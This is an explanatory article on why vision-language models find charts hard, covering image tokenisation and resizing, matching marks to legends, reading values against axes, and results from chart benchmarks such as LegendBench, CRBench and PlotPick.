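# Why charts are hard for vision-language models: reading, calculating and combining evidence

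## What a chart question asks of a model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to answer questions about charts, such as which product sold most, how far a rate fell between two years, or whether two curves cross. Researchers have treated this as a separate problem for most of a decade. *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early data set of more than three million questions about computer-drawn bar charts, and the best systems then available for answering questions about photographs did badly on it. Those systems are long obsolete, but the view that charts are harder than photographs still appears in the opening pages of new papers. To judge that view, a reader needs some knowledge of how a chart encodes numbers and what a model receives when it is shown a chart.

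### How a chart encodes data

*Data Verbalisation* (Murrell, 2025) sets out the standard account, in which a designer encodes each data value as a visual feature of a symbol, such as its length, position or colour, and a reader decodes the feature back into the value. These symbols are called marks, and they include bars, points, lines and the slices of a pie. Marks that belong together form a series and usually share a colour or line style. The scale is the rule that turns values into features. On a bar chart, for example, a count of zero becomes a bar of no length, and a count of 100 becomes a bar twice as long as the one for 50.

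A reader needs text to run the scale backwards. Murrell shows this by deleting all the words and numbers from a bar chart of youth offenders in New Zealand. Some bars still look taller than others, but nobody can tell what the colours stand for or how many offenders a bar represents. An axis supplies the numbers through labelled ticks at known positions, and a legend supplies the names by pairing a sample of each colour with a word. To use the legend, a reader has to match each word to the colour sample beside it, then match that sample to the marks in the plot that look like it.

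Some visual features show quantities better than others. Designers mostly keep hue for categories because, unlike length, it has no order or ratios. In experiments reviewed by *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), people read values most accurately from position along a common axis, followed by position on axes that do not line up, then length, angle and area, and finally colour. That ranking describes people, but Mukherjee and Ren (2025) tested nine models on six encodings in *EncQA* and found that scores on the same task varied substantially with the encoding, so a result on bars may not hold for bubbles or heat maps.

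Suppose a bar chart shows three products, A, B and C, in 2024 and 2025. Each product has two bars side by side, and a legend shows which colour stands for which year. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80 with a tick every 20. The plot is 400 pixels high, so one unit is 5 pixels. The bars have no printed values. The question is which product grew by the largest percentage, and what that percentage is.

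| Product | 2024 | 2025 | Bar heights in pixels | Rise in units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 64 | 250 and 320 | 14 | 28.0% |
| B | 42 | 56 | 210 and 280 | 14 | 33.3% |
| C | 30 | 36 | 150 and 180 | 6 | 20.0% |

The answer is B, which rose by 33.3%. A has the tallest bar in both years, and A and B rose by the same number of units, so finding the answer requires dividing each rise by its starting value.

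### How the image reaches the language model

In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), an adapter passes them to a language model, and the language model writes the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual encoder, which cuts the image into patches, small squares of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. A transformer, a network in which each patch can draw on information from all the others, then refines the vectors. The vector for the top edge of a bar may therefore also contain information about the axis beside it.

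*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the whole path compactly. The encoder E maps an image x to patch vectors V = E(x). The adapter P maps each vector separately into the space that the language model uses for words, giving Z = P(V). The language model then processes Z and the embedded question as a single sequence, as if the image vectors were words. It never receives pixels, so it can work out the height of a bar only from information preserved in those vectors.

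Many models also shorten the sequence before it reaches the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the adapter merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, the unit that the language model takes in. The Qwen Team first trained this adapter alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data, and then trained the encoder, adapter and language model together (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 compresses the sequence more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging reduces these to 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide.

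Some models have no separate visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts the design of Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which raw patches pass through little more than a few normalisation and linear layers before reaching the language model. The design adds learned vectors for each patch's position along the image's two axes. Positional information matters more than usual on a chart, where the height of an edge represents a value.

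Anthropic's *Vision* guide says that each visual token covers a patch of 28 × 28 pixels, and OpenAI's documentation gives 32 × 32 for gpt-6-astra. On the A/B/C chart, one patch therefore spans 5.6 units of the axis in Claude and 6.4 in gpt-6-astra. The whole rise of product C is 30 pixels, about the height of one patch.

A 28-pixel patch contains 28 rows of pixels, and its vector can in principle record the row at which the bar ends, so the precision is not capped at 5 or 6 units. Whether the vector does record that row depends on what the encoder learned to keep. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that encoders trained to match images with captions favour meaning and discard fine spatial structure, but it bases this on the training objective, not on measurements on charts.

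Resizing can remove detail before the image reaches the encoder. Claude models from version 4.7 on shrink any image whose long edge exceeds 2,576 pixels. If the A/B/C chart sat in one corner of a 3,840 × 2,160 image, a unit on its axis would shrink from 5 pixels to about 3.4. OpenAI's setting for original detail keeps such an image at full size, while its "high" setting shrinks it to fit 2,500 patches.

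### The steps from picture to answer

The question about the three products needs five steps:

1. Find the six bars, and tell them apart from gridlines, axes and the colour samples in the legend.
2. Match each bar to a product through the label beneath it and to a year through the legend. Papers often call this step grounding.
3. Read six values. B's bar for 2024 ends 10 pixels above the tick for 40, and ticks lie 100 pixels apart, so its value is 40 + 20 × 10/100 = 42.
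4. Compute three growth rates, for B (56 − 42)/42.
5. Compare the three rates, then name the product and the figure.

Others divide the process differently. Mukherjee and Ren distinguish perceiving visual features, mapping them to data and using the mapped values to answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LegendBench*, follow older psychological work on graph reading and divide the process into encoding, binding and inference. Cărbune, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *Chart-based Reasoning*, describe extracting values, then grouping or computing with them, then reasoning with the results. Keeping matching and value reading apart is useful because a model that assigns a bar to the wrong year has made a different mistake from one that misjudges the bar's height, even if both produce the same wrong percentage.

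The steps describe what the question requires, not what happens inside a model, which may write out all six values before it calculates or answer in one go. A right answer does not prove that every step went well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the order of the legend entries to rank the series, which gives correct answers whenever the two orders agree. On the A/B/C chart, a blind guess at the product is right one time in three, and a model that misreads every bar by the same factor still gets all the percentages right.

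OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, which is relevant to step 2, and with tasks that need precise spatial localization, such as step 3. Anthropic describes the coordinates that Claude gives for things in an image as approximate.

### What differs from a question about a photograph

Moving a dog 10 pixels to the left in a photograph leaves the answers to nearly all questions about the picture unchanged, but the same shift in the top of a bar can change the answer to a question about a chart. If a model places the end of B's 2024 bar at 44 instead of 42, an error of about a third of a patch, B's growth comes out at 27.3%, below A's 28%. Kafle and colleagues drew this contrast in 2018 with a street scene. Overall brightness is enough to infer sunny weather, and repainting the fire hydrant affects only questions about the hydrant, whereas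 a small edit to a bar chart can change all the information in it.

Their example of such an edit was to shuffle the colours in the legend. The word "red" refers to the same colour in every photograph, but what red stands for in a chart is arbitrary and applies only to that chart. Suppose someone swaps the two colour samples in the A/B/C legend but leaves the bars unchanged. B now falls from 56 to 42, a loss of 25%, while A loses 21.9% and C 16.7%. The question of which product grew fastest has no answer, since none grew. Zhang and colleagues built LegendBench around this property. Because a legend is separate from the marks, an experimenter can swap its entries without touching the data and check whether a model's answers change as they should.

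Photographs also contain a lot of repetition. A lawn is green over thousands of pixels, and half of them would be enough to show it. Charts have plenty of blank space, but only a few pixels show where a bar ends, and nothing else in the chart repeats that information unless the designer also printed the value. *Disagree to Prune* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares methods that save computation by discarding most of an image's visual tokens before the language model answers. With all its tokens, the open model InternVL3-38B scored 88.9 on ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions, and 67.5 and 83.4 on GQA and VQAv2, two sets of questions about photographs. With only 2.5% of the tokens, it scored 17.7 to 25.5 on ChartQA under six of the eight existing methods, less than a third of its full score. Under the same six methods, it scored 48.2 to 58.4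 on GQA and 51.7 to 67.4 on VQAv2.

SGL, a method that keeps the tokens to which a small vision-language model attends most, did much better on charts, keeping the ChartQA score at 60.9. So the evidence for one chart question seems to fit into a few tokens, provided they are the right ones. The gap between charts and photographs is hard to interpret, however, because many photo questions call for a yes or a no, which a model can guess with hardly any image left. On TextVQA, which tests reading words in photographs, the same six methods cut the score from 83.7 to between 15.4 and 41.2. Li and colleagues found that pruning mostly affects questions that depend on a small detail such as a word or a digit, which photographs can also contain.

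The remaining difference is that general knowledge helps more with photographs than with charts. A model can often answer a question about a photograph without looking, because bananas are usually yellow and kitchens usually have sinks, but it can't work out from general knowledge that product B grew by 33.3%. Kafle and colleagues noted that many questions in the first version of the most popular photo dataset of the time could be answered without the image, a fault that the second version greatly reduced. Experimenters can check for this fault with a blind control, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* does, by giving the same model the same question without the picture.

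Many other chart questions make shortcuts easier. Mukherjee and Ren show one from ChartQA whose answer is printed on the chart, so a model can copy the text without judging the length of the bar. If a chart shows a famous statistic, the model may already partly know it from training. Mukherjee and Ren designed the questions in EncQA to rule out both shortcuts, and the A/B/C chart also rules them out because its products are anonymous and its bars have no printed values.

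Recent papers often start by contrasting charts with photographs. *See Less, See Right* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that charts, unlike natural scenes, demand "precise value perception". *CharTool* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chart reasoning from general visual question answering by the overlapping points, crossing trend lines and dense numbers in charts. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that models need to handle geometry, numbers and language at once. The papers use these difficulties to motivate a new training method, a model with tools and a data set, respectively.

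How hard a chart or photograph is for a vision-language model depends on the question, so the claim that charts are harder than photographs is imprecise. A model only has to read one line to give the title of the A/B/C chart, while most humans could not count the people in a photograph of a full stadium. Anyone testing the claim fairly has to specify which questions they are comparing, for which model and at which date.

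## Finding the marks and matching them to the legend

To answer the question about products A, B and C, a model first has to find six bars and match each one to a product and a year. This is easy when the bars are wide and in only two colours. But professional charts can contain dozens of marks, some only a pixel or two wide or partly hidden behind others, and often the only way to identify a mark is to match its colour to a sample at the edge of the figure.

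### Marks that models miss

A Sankey diagram shows flows between categories as bands, with wider bands for larger amounts. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models on 100 questions about professional charts. One question was about the flows into one sector of a Sankey diagram. Every model got it wrong, finding the largest flow but missing the three thinner ones beside it. Faint and overlapping marks caused similar failures on other charts.

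A thin band covers few pixels, so it has little effect on the patch vectors, even when the answer depends on it. The omission is also hard to notice, because an answer that leaves out three flows can look as complete as one that includes them. The case is weak evidence of how common such omissions are, since Garre and colleagues kept only questions that at least one frontier model had failed. But all the models missed the same three flows, which suggests that they share a weakness.

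Another of their examples uses a wind rose, which shows how often the wind blew from each direction and divides each spoke into segments by wind speed. The question asks which three directions most often had wind above 8.5 metres per second. The correct answer is south, south-south-west and west. A typical wrong answer replaced west with south-west, a direction with almost no wind that strong. A reader has to pick out the high-speed segments on every spoke and ignore the rest.

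Models can miscount by including items that don't qualify. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a line chart of posts about decision fatigue and asked how many years had 12 or fewer. The correct answer is five. The chart labels the 2016 point as 12, and the line falls from 2015 to 2016 and then rises to 2017, so neither neighbouring year qualifies. The model tried to estimate each year's value, put 2015 below 12 and answered six.

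Correct counts can be misleading too. Another question shows the episodes of *The Simpsons* as coloured squares, with one row per season, and asks for the median number of episodes in the first nine seasons. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, gave up on counting the squares. GPT-4.1 and a Mistral model both answered correctly and gave identical counts for all nine seasons. They may have counted every row correctly, but because the series is famous, they may instead have recalled its episode counts.

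### Lines that cross

To follow a line through a crossing, a reader has to identify the same line on the other side. Distinct colours make this easy, but if two lines look alike, only their direction tells them apart. *TraversalBench* (2026) describes following one continuous path as often straightforward for people but "surprisingly brittle" for models. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) reports that models in the *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) experiments drifted from the path they were tracing to a nearby one that looked similar. A model that did this at a crossing on a line chart would give the right values before the crossing and another series' values after it.

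On real charts, models seem to have more trouble picking out the right marks than following a line. Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude failed to pick out objects by a visual feature, such as legend colour, shape or pattern, in 34% of its wrong answers and Gemini in 28%, although only 20% of a sample of questions required this. Claude made errors in following a line or arrow in 14% of its wrong answers and Gemini in 12%, although 26% of the sampled questions required it. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but both models show the same contrast.

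### The ChartMuseum case study

Tang and colleagues also built artificial charts without written data, to test models when they can't rely on text. A script drew density plots, histograms, line charts, scatter plots and violin plots (which show the spread of a set of values as a symmetrical outline). For each chart, it chose which figure would have a certain property, such as a long tail to the left, and generated the others to fit. The test had 13 questions, such as which line is the most volatile, which scatter plot has the strongest clustering, or which histograms are skewed to the left.

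The number of figures in the image, n, set the complexity and ranged from 3 to 9 (4 to 9 for histograms). All n figures lay on top of one another in the overlay version, while each had its own panel in the subplot version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100 examples for each question category. Two computer scientists who had not helped make the charts answered 1,560 items between them, with n at 3, 6 and 9 (4, 6 and 9 for histograms).

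Tang and colleagues' curves show that the model's accuracy on histograms fell steadily as n rose, in both the overlay and the subplot version, while people's accuracy barely changed. On the other chart types, people generally stayed at 100% at all three levels, while the model's accuracy either fell as n rose or levelled off, with accuracy similar to people's or lower.

Guessing may explain part of the decline. If a question has one right answer, a random guess is correct one time in three with three figures and one time in nine with nine. A model that could solve half the items and guessed the rest would drop from 67% to 56%, even if its ability to read the figures stayed the same. This explanation is weaker for the histograms, because those questions ask for every figure with the property, which is hard to guess however many figures there are. The study also covers only one model, from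 early 2025.

A newer model's accuracy fell only slightly in a related experiment. *Hierarchical Visual Agent* (2026) placed a target chart alongside one, three or five randomly generated charts. The accuracy of a large Qwen3-VL model fell from 88.5% on the target chart alone to 83.1% with six panels. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 90.1% to 87.5%. This test was easier, however, because the questions resembled those in ChartQA and the model only had to ignore the extra panels.

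### Colours and legend positions in ChartAB

In *ChartAB*, Bansal, Soselia and colleagues (2025) asked models to write down what a chart contains. They took charts with known data and plotting code, changed one to three data values or a visual property, and redrew the charts. This gave them more than 9,000 test items with exact answers. For a single chart, a model had to recover the data table, the colour of each bar, line or sector, the position of the legend, or the size, weight and font of the text. For a pair of charts, it had to list the differences.

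The comparison had two stages. The model first wrote out the contents of each chart, then compared the two written versions. For data and colours, it earned up to 10 points, half for naming the elements that differed and half for giving their values. Bansal and colleagues checked the benefit of the two stages with Phi-3.5, a small open model, on pairs that differed in one data value:

| Chart type | Both charts at once | Two stages |
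|---|---|---|
| Bar, values printed | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Bar | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Line, values printed | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Line | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 3D bar | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Radar | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Several axes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Box | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rose | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two-stage method gets the best performance a model is capable of, but their results support this only for bar and line charts. On the other five chart types, the method made no difference or slightly reduced performance, presumably because writing out a chart helps only if the model can read it.

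The full test covered five models: GPT-4o, Phi-3.5, InternVL-2.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o at finding a changed data value on most chart types, and LLaVA-1.6 did worse than most of the others. GPT-4o was best at locating legends. Phi-3.5 tended to place them in the upper left wherever they were, and the other three models favoured the upper right. Most of the models identified text size and font correctly less than 20% of the time, and text weight about 60% of the time.

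All five models were weak at identifying colours. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between the true colour and the model's answer in RGB space, where the red, green and blue components each run from 0 to 255. The median error was above 50 for every model. Pure red and pure blue are 361 apart, so a model with an error of around 50 would rarely confuse them, but it could easily confuse two neighbouring shades of blue.

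To match a bar to the legend, however, a model only has to recognise that the bar and the legend sample are the same colour, without naming that colour precisely. Changing the colours in a pair of charts disrupted the models' data comparisons less than moving the legend or changing the text style did, which suggests that poor colour naming did limited harm as long as the colours were distinct.

By the end of 2025 the best models were also much better at seeing colour. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a chart, one with a deliberate flaw. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better version whichever was shown first. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the same position would score zero. On colour flaws, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.3%, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 93.2%,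 GPT-5.2 89.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model of the generation that Bansal and colleagues tested, scored 8.6%.

### From the legend to the marks

A model can read a legend correctly and still fail to match its entries to the marks on the chart. *LegendBench* asks separately what the legend says and which marks an entry refers to. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, scored 91.1% on reading the legend and 84.4% on matching it to the marks. The gap was wider for open models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.2% on reading and 69.0% on matching, and Qwen3-8B scored 75.5% and 52.9%.

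*From Charts to Code* (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce a chart by writing code, contains an example of this failure. The model identified the order of the colours in the legend but did not apply it to the marks in the plot. *Charts-of-Thought* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes misinterpreted colours, particularly in stacked and grouped bar charts. The A/B/C chart is a grouped bar chart, but it has only two colours.

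Zhang and colleagues applied their legend edits to 900 charts. Some edits, such as reordering the entries or moving the legend, should not affect the answer, while others change how the marks match the legend. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly both before and after the edit in 76.9% of the harmless cases and 80.2% of the cases where the matching changed. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 61.2% and 31.0%. The smaller model was fairly stable when only the legend's appearance changed, but it often failed to update its answer when the matching changed.

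### Labels near the wrong mark

Designers can avoid legends by printing each label next to its mark. This makes matching easier for people, but it gives models another shortcut, matching each label to whatever is nearest. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested for this shortcut in November 2026 with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value, as on a hiking map. They marked a point and asked whether its value was higher or lower than most of the values around it. Only the ring around the point and the next ring outward had printed values, and a reader had to compare them to answer.

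Each value was always on its own line. In the control version, the inner ring's value was about 50 pixels from the point and the outer ring's value was at least 122 pixels away. In the conflict version, the outer ring's value was closer to the point. A model that took the nearest number as the inner ring's value would get the control version right and the conflict version wrong.

Accuracy fell from 99% on the control version to 59% on the conflict version for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 99% to 75% for Claude Fable 5.2, from 96% to 48% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 82% to 21% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna scored well below the 50% expected from guessing because it mostly followed the nearest label. Two authors took a blind test of the same kind and answered 107 of 108 questions correctly.

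The open models in the study could usually read both numbers. Even on plots where they had transcribed both correctly, seven of the eight models that could be compared did significantly worse on the conflict version. Contour plots are unusual charts, but on scatter plots with printed group names, the same deliberately misleading label placement also lowered the accuracy of all seven open models in the main test. Kawakatsu and colleagues did not test the commercial models on the scatter plots, so whether the frontier models would also do worse on them is unknown.

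### Image size, thin lines and small text

Shrinking an image makes both finding and matching harder. Suppose a chart 3,840 pixels wide contains a black line one pixel wide. Shrinking the chart to Claude's limit of 2,576 pixels reduces the line to two-thirds of a pixel. A pixel can only have one colour, so resizing typically blends the line with the white background and leaves it dark grey. A line that was already pale may almost disappear. Two lines with a one-pixel gap between them can merge, and the gaps in a dashed line can fill in, making it hard to match if the legend distinguishes a dashed series from a solid one. Digits 12 pixels high shrink to 8. OpenAI's "high" setting would shrink a 3,840 × 2,160 image to a little over half its width, leaving the digits less than 7 pixels high.

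Some models avoid shrinking a large image by cutting it into tiles and encoding each tile separately. This keeps thin lines and small text at full size, but makes it harder to match lines to the legend. The legend may be in a different tile from the lines it describes, and a line that crosses a tile border is split into two fragments, which the language model has to reconnect. Adding a small copy of the whole image shows how the tiles fit together, but thin lines are shrunk again in that copy.

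Resizing is unlikely to explain most of the failures in Chartography, where the median image was only 990 pixels wide. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by enlarging their contour plots, and by cropping to the area around the marked point and magnifying it threefold. The table gives accuracy on the conflict version:

| Model | Original | Enlarged 2× | Enlarged 3× | Magnified crop |
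|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 84% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 63% | 67% | 81% |

They rightly stress that enlarging the image did not remove the gap between the control and conflict versions, so resolution alone cannot explain the error. But in the table, a larger image helped all three models considerably, and cropping helped even more. Since the crop and the threefold enlargement magnify the plot equally, the extra gain probably comes from removing the surrounding lines. Neither method closed the gap in the seven open models where it was significant.

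### How a wrong match reaches the answer

Errors in finding and matching often look like errors in reasoning, because the model reasons carefully from the wrong marks. In *CURV*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 60 questions from CharXiv, a benchmark of figures from scientific papers. Reasoning step by step, the model got 28 wrong, and they attributed 17 of those errors to visual failures, 6 to reasoning and 5 to the final answer. The visual failures they describe include misread values and reasoning steps that don't focus on the right part of the chart. When they gave the model the relevant visual information, written by people, it got only 8 questions wrong.

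Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.2% of LegendBench's reasoning questions correctly, and 84.9% of those where it had got the earlier steps right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 53.7% and 79.5%. Charts that are easy to read may also come with easier reasoning questions, so the gap between the two figures probably overstates how many reasoning errors begin with a wrong match.

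The A/B/C data show how such an error travels. Suppose the designer puts the years on the horizontal axis and gives each product a colour, so that the legend now identifies the products. A model that swaps the colours of A and B reads 42 and 56 for A, and 50 and 64 for B. Each number is the correct height of a real bar, and the model can calculate both growth rates without a mistake. It then names the wrong product. If it confuses the two colours only in 2025, the result is different again:

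| Matching | Growth of A | Growth of B | Growth of C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | B, 33.3% |
| A and B swapped in both years | 33.3% | 28.0% | 20.0% | A, 33.3% |
| A and B swapped in 2025 only | 12.0% | 52.4% | 20.0% | B, 52.4% |

Checking the arithmetic would not reveal either swap, and checking the final answer might not either. The model that swapped A and B in both years would be right if the question asked only for the highest growth rate, and the model that swapped them just in 2025 would be right if it asked only which product had that rate.

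## Reading values against the axes

A model that has matched all six bars to their products and years still needs the bars' values to answer the question. Unless the values are printed on the chart, the model has to work them out by comparing the end of each bar with the axis.

### From pixels to a value

A reader finds two ticks with printed numbers, measures how far the mark lies between them, and takes the same fraction of the difference between the numbers. If the ticks sit at positions p₁ and p₂ and stand for the values v₁ and v₂, a mark at position p has the value

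v = v₁ + (p − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁) × (v₂ − v₁)

Product C's bar for 2025 ends at row 220 of a plot 400 pixels high. Image rows are usually numbered from the top down, so the zero line is at row 400, the tick for 20 at row 300 and the tick for 40 at row 200. The bar therefore ends (220 − 300)/(200 − 300) = 0.8 of the way from the tick for 20 to the tick for 40, and its value is 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36.

The formula assumes that equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The reader then has to interpolate between the logarithms:

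log v = log v₁ + (p − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁) × (log v₂ − log v₁)

On a logarithmic axis, a mark halfway between 10 and 100 has a logarithm of 1.5, so its value is about 31.6, whereas the linear formula would give 55. It takes a third tick to tell which formula applies, because 10 and 100 can be neighbours on either kind of axis. The axis is logarithmic if the next tick at the same spacing is 1,000, and linear if it is 190.

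The effect of a small position error also depends on the kind of axis. On the A/B/C chart's linear axis, 5 pixels always equal one unit, so a 5-pixel error is 1.6% of A's value of 64 but 3.3% of C's 30. On a logarithmic axis with 100 pixels for each factor of ten, placing a mark 5 pixels too high makes the value 12% too large anywhere on the axis.

Even small open models can read simple bar charts accurately. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) drew 500 charts with one to three series, no gridlines, and an axis that ran from zero to at most 60 with ticks every 5 or 10. They asked the models for the exact whole-number value of each bar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97.6% of the 5,932 questions right and InternVL3.5-8B got 97.3%.

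They then changed one feature of each chart and counted how often a model read both versions correctly. When they changed the bar's height, or swapped legend entries or category labels, both models got about 95% of the pairs right, roughly what two independent readings, each 97% accurate, would give. When they changed the axis scale, the figure fell to 72.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85.0% for InternVL3.5-8B.

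A model that measured every bar against the ticks should handle a new scale about as well as a new bar height. The two models seem to use the ticks less reliably than one would expect from their scores on the original charts, though the new scales may also have been harder to read for some other reason.

The axis title matters too, since it usually gives the unit. *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026) found that most models made more character errors when copying vertical-axis titles than horizontal-axis titles, probably because the vertical text is rotated.

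### Charts with and without printed values

If the designer prints "36" above C's bar, the model only has to match the number to the bar and copy it, without interpolating from the axis. This shortcut is common in benchmarks. EncQA (Mukherjee et al.) reports that the text on the chart was enough to answer 81% of the 1,250 human-written test questions in ChartQA. A model can therefore do well on ChartQA even if it reads axes poorly.

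Xu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ChartBench*, measured how much models depended on printed values. They plotted charts of 42 kinds, most of them without printed values, and for some data tables they drew one version with values and one without. In most tasks the model judged two statements about a chart, one true and one false, and scored only if it got both right, so random guessing would score 25%. In the last task it had to give a number within 5% of the correct one. A later version of the study added GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage correct on the paired charts:

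| Task | GPT-4V, values printed | GPT-4V, no values | GPT-4o, values printed | GPT-4o, no values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the chart type | 92.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Compare values | 67.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Judge the chart as a whole, such as its maximum | 72.5 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Judge a single value | 72.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| Give a number | 82.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 32.5 |

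Without the printed values, both models could still recognise the chart, and GPT-4o could still tell which of two values was larger, but both became much worse at reading the values themselves. GPT-4V's 7.5% on single values is well below chance because it often gave the same verdict on the true statement and the false one. Nearly all these scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on only about 40 questions. A change of 10 points could easily be noise, but the falls of 42 to 67 points in the last two rows are too large to be noise.

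The gap was smaller for many of the weaker models, some of which could hardly read the charts even with the values printed. These results are old, since GPT-4V dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024.

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2025) introduced CRBench, a benchmark that contains only charts without printed values. It has 2,453 questions, 2,101 on charts drawn by code and 352 on real charts from sources such as Statista and Our World in Data. Every question asks for a numerical estimate, which must be within 2% of the true value. Zhang and colleagues chose that margin after a trial in which people's estimates stayed within it. Many other chart benchmarks allow 5%. On the A/B/C chart, a reading of C's 30 would have to be within 3 pixels, compared with 7.5 pixels under the 5% margin.

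| Charts | People | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 93.7 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| Bar | 90.1 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 22.4 |
| Radar | 84.0 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Scatter | 77.9 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 25.8 |
| Combination | 77.3 | 71.0 | 55.5 | 19.9 |
| Box | 74.7 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 33.0 |
| Area | 56.7 | 28.1 | 32.9 | 15.2 |
| Real bar | 80.4 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 15.2 |
| Real line | 65.2 | 60.9 | 47.0 | 27.0 |
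| Real combination | 52.0 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| All | 78.6 | 66.3 | 55.3 | 21.7 |

The CRBench data do not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models rely mainly on recognising text and do little real visual reasoning about charts. CRBench has no versions of the same charts with printed values, so it measures how well models estimate but not what they do instead when they estimate badly. The conclusion doesn't fit Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which read 84% of the bars to within 2% with no printed values to copy, compared with 90% for people. It fits GPT-4o's low score better, but trying to estimate and doing so inaccurately would also produce a low score.

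The largest gap between people and models is on radar charts, which show each value as a distance from the centre along a spoke. Designers often print the scale on only one spoke, so readers have to apply it to the others. People were almost as accurate on these charts as on bar charts, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell by more than two-thirds.

### Whether newer models still need the labels

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison than CRBench. The researchers drew each of 50 bar, line and pie charts with and without printed values, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the data. The average error was 1.8% with printed values and 7.4% without when they asked for one value at a time, and 1.3% and 7.2% when they asked for the whole table. So printed values still helped a model from 2025, although an average error of 7% is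 much less severe than the collapse reported in ChartBench.

These errors are hard to notice. In a separate test by He and colleagues on 200 charts from ChartQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table with the right rows and columns 97% of the time, so a user who glances at the output sees nothing wrong. They also interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts, one of whom had noticed that models often repeat a value in several consecutive cells.

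The evidence for models from 2026 is less direct. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine recent models, most small or mid-sized and some from late 2025, along with DePlot, an older system that only converts charts into tables. All ten scored higher on bar and line charts with printed values than on plain ones, by 0.7 to 18.5 points. But the two groups contained different charts, and in 11 of the 20 comparisons the margin of error included zero. The scoring was also lenient, since it checked whether the right numbers appeared in the table but not whether they were in the right cells. The gap looks much smaller than it was for GPT-4V and GPT-4o, but the size of the change can't be calculated from these two studies.

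Carstensen's other test shows how precise the readings are. It used 529 charts from PlotQA, a set of computer-drawn plots that apparently have no printed values. Most were horizontal bar charts. The table shows how the scores change with the error allowed. They combine the share of true values that the model found with the share of its own numbers that were correct:

| Model | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 2% | Within 1% |
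|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.1 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.7 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2 | 74.0 | 64.9 | 53.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 64.6 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 31.7 |

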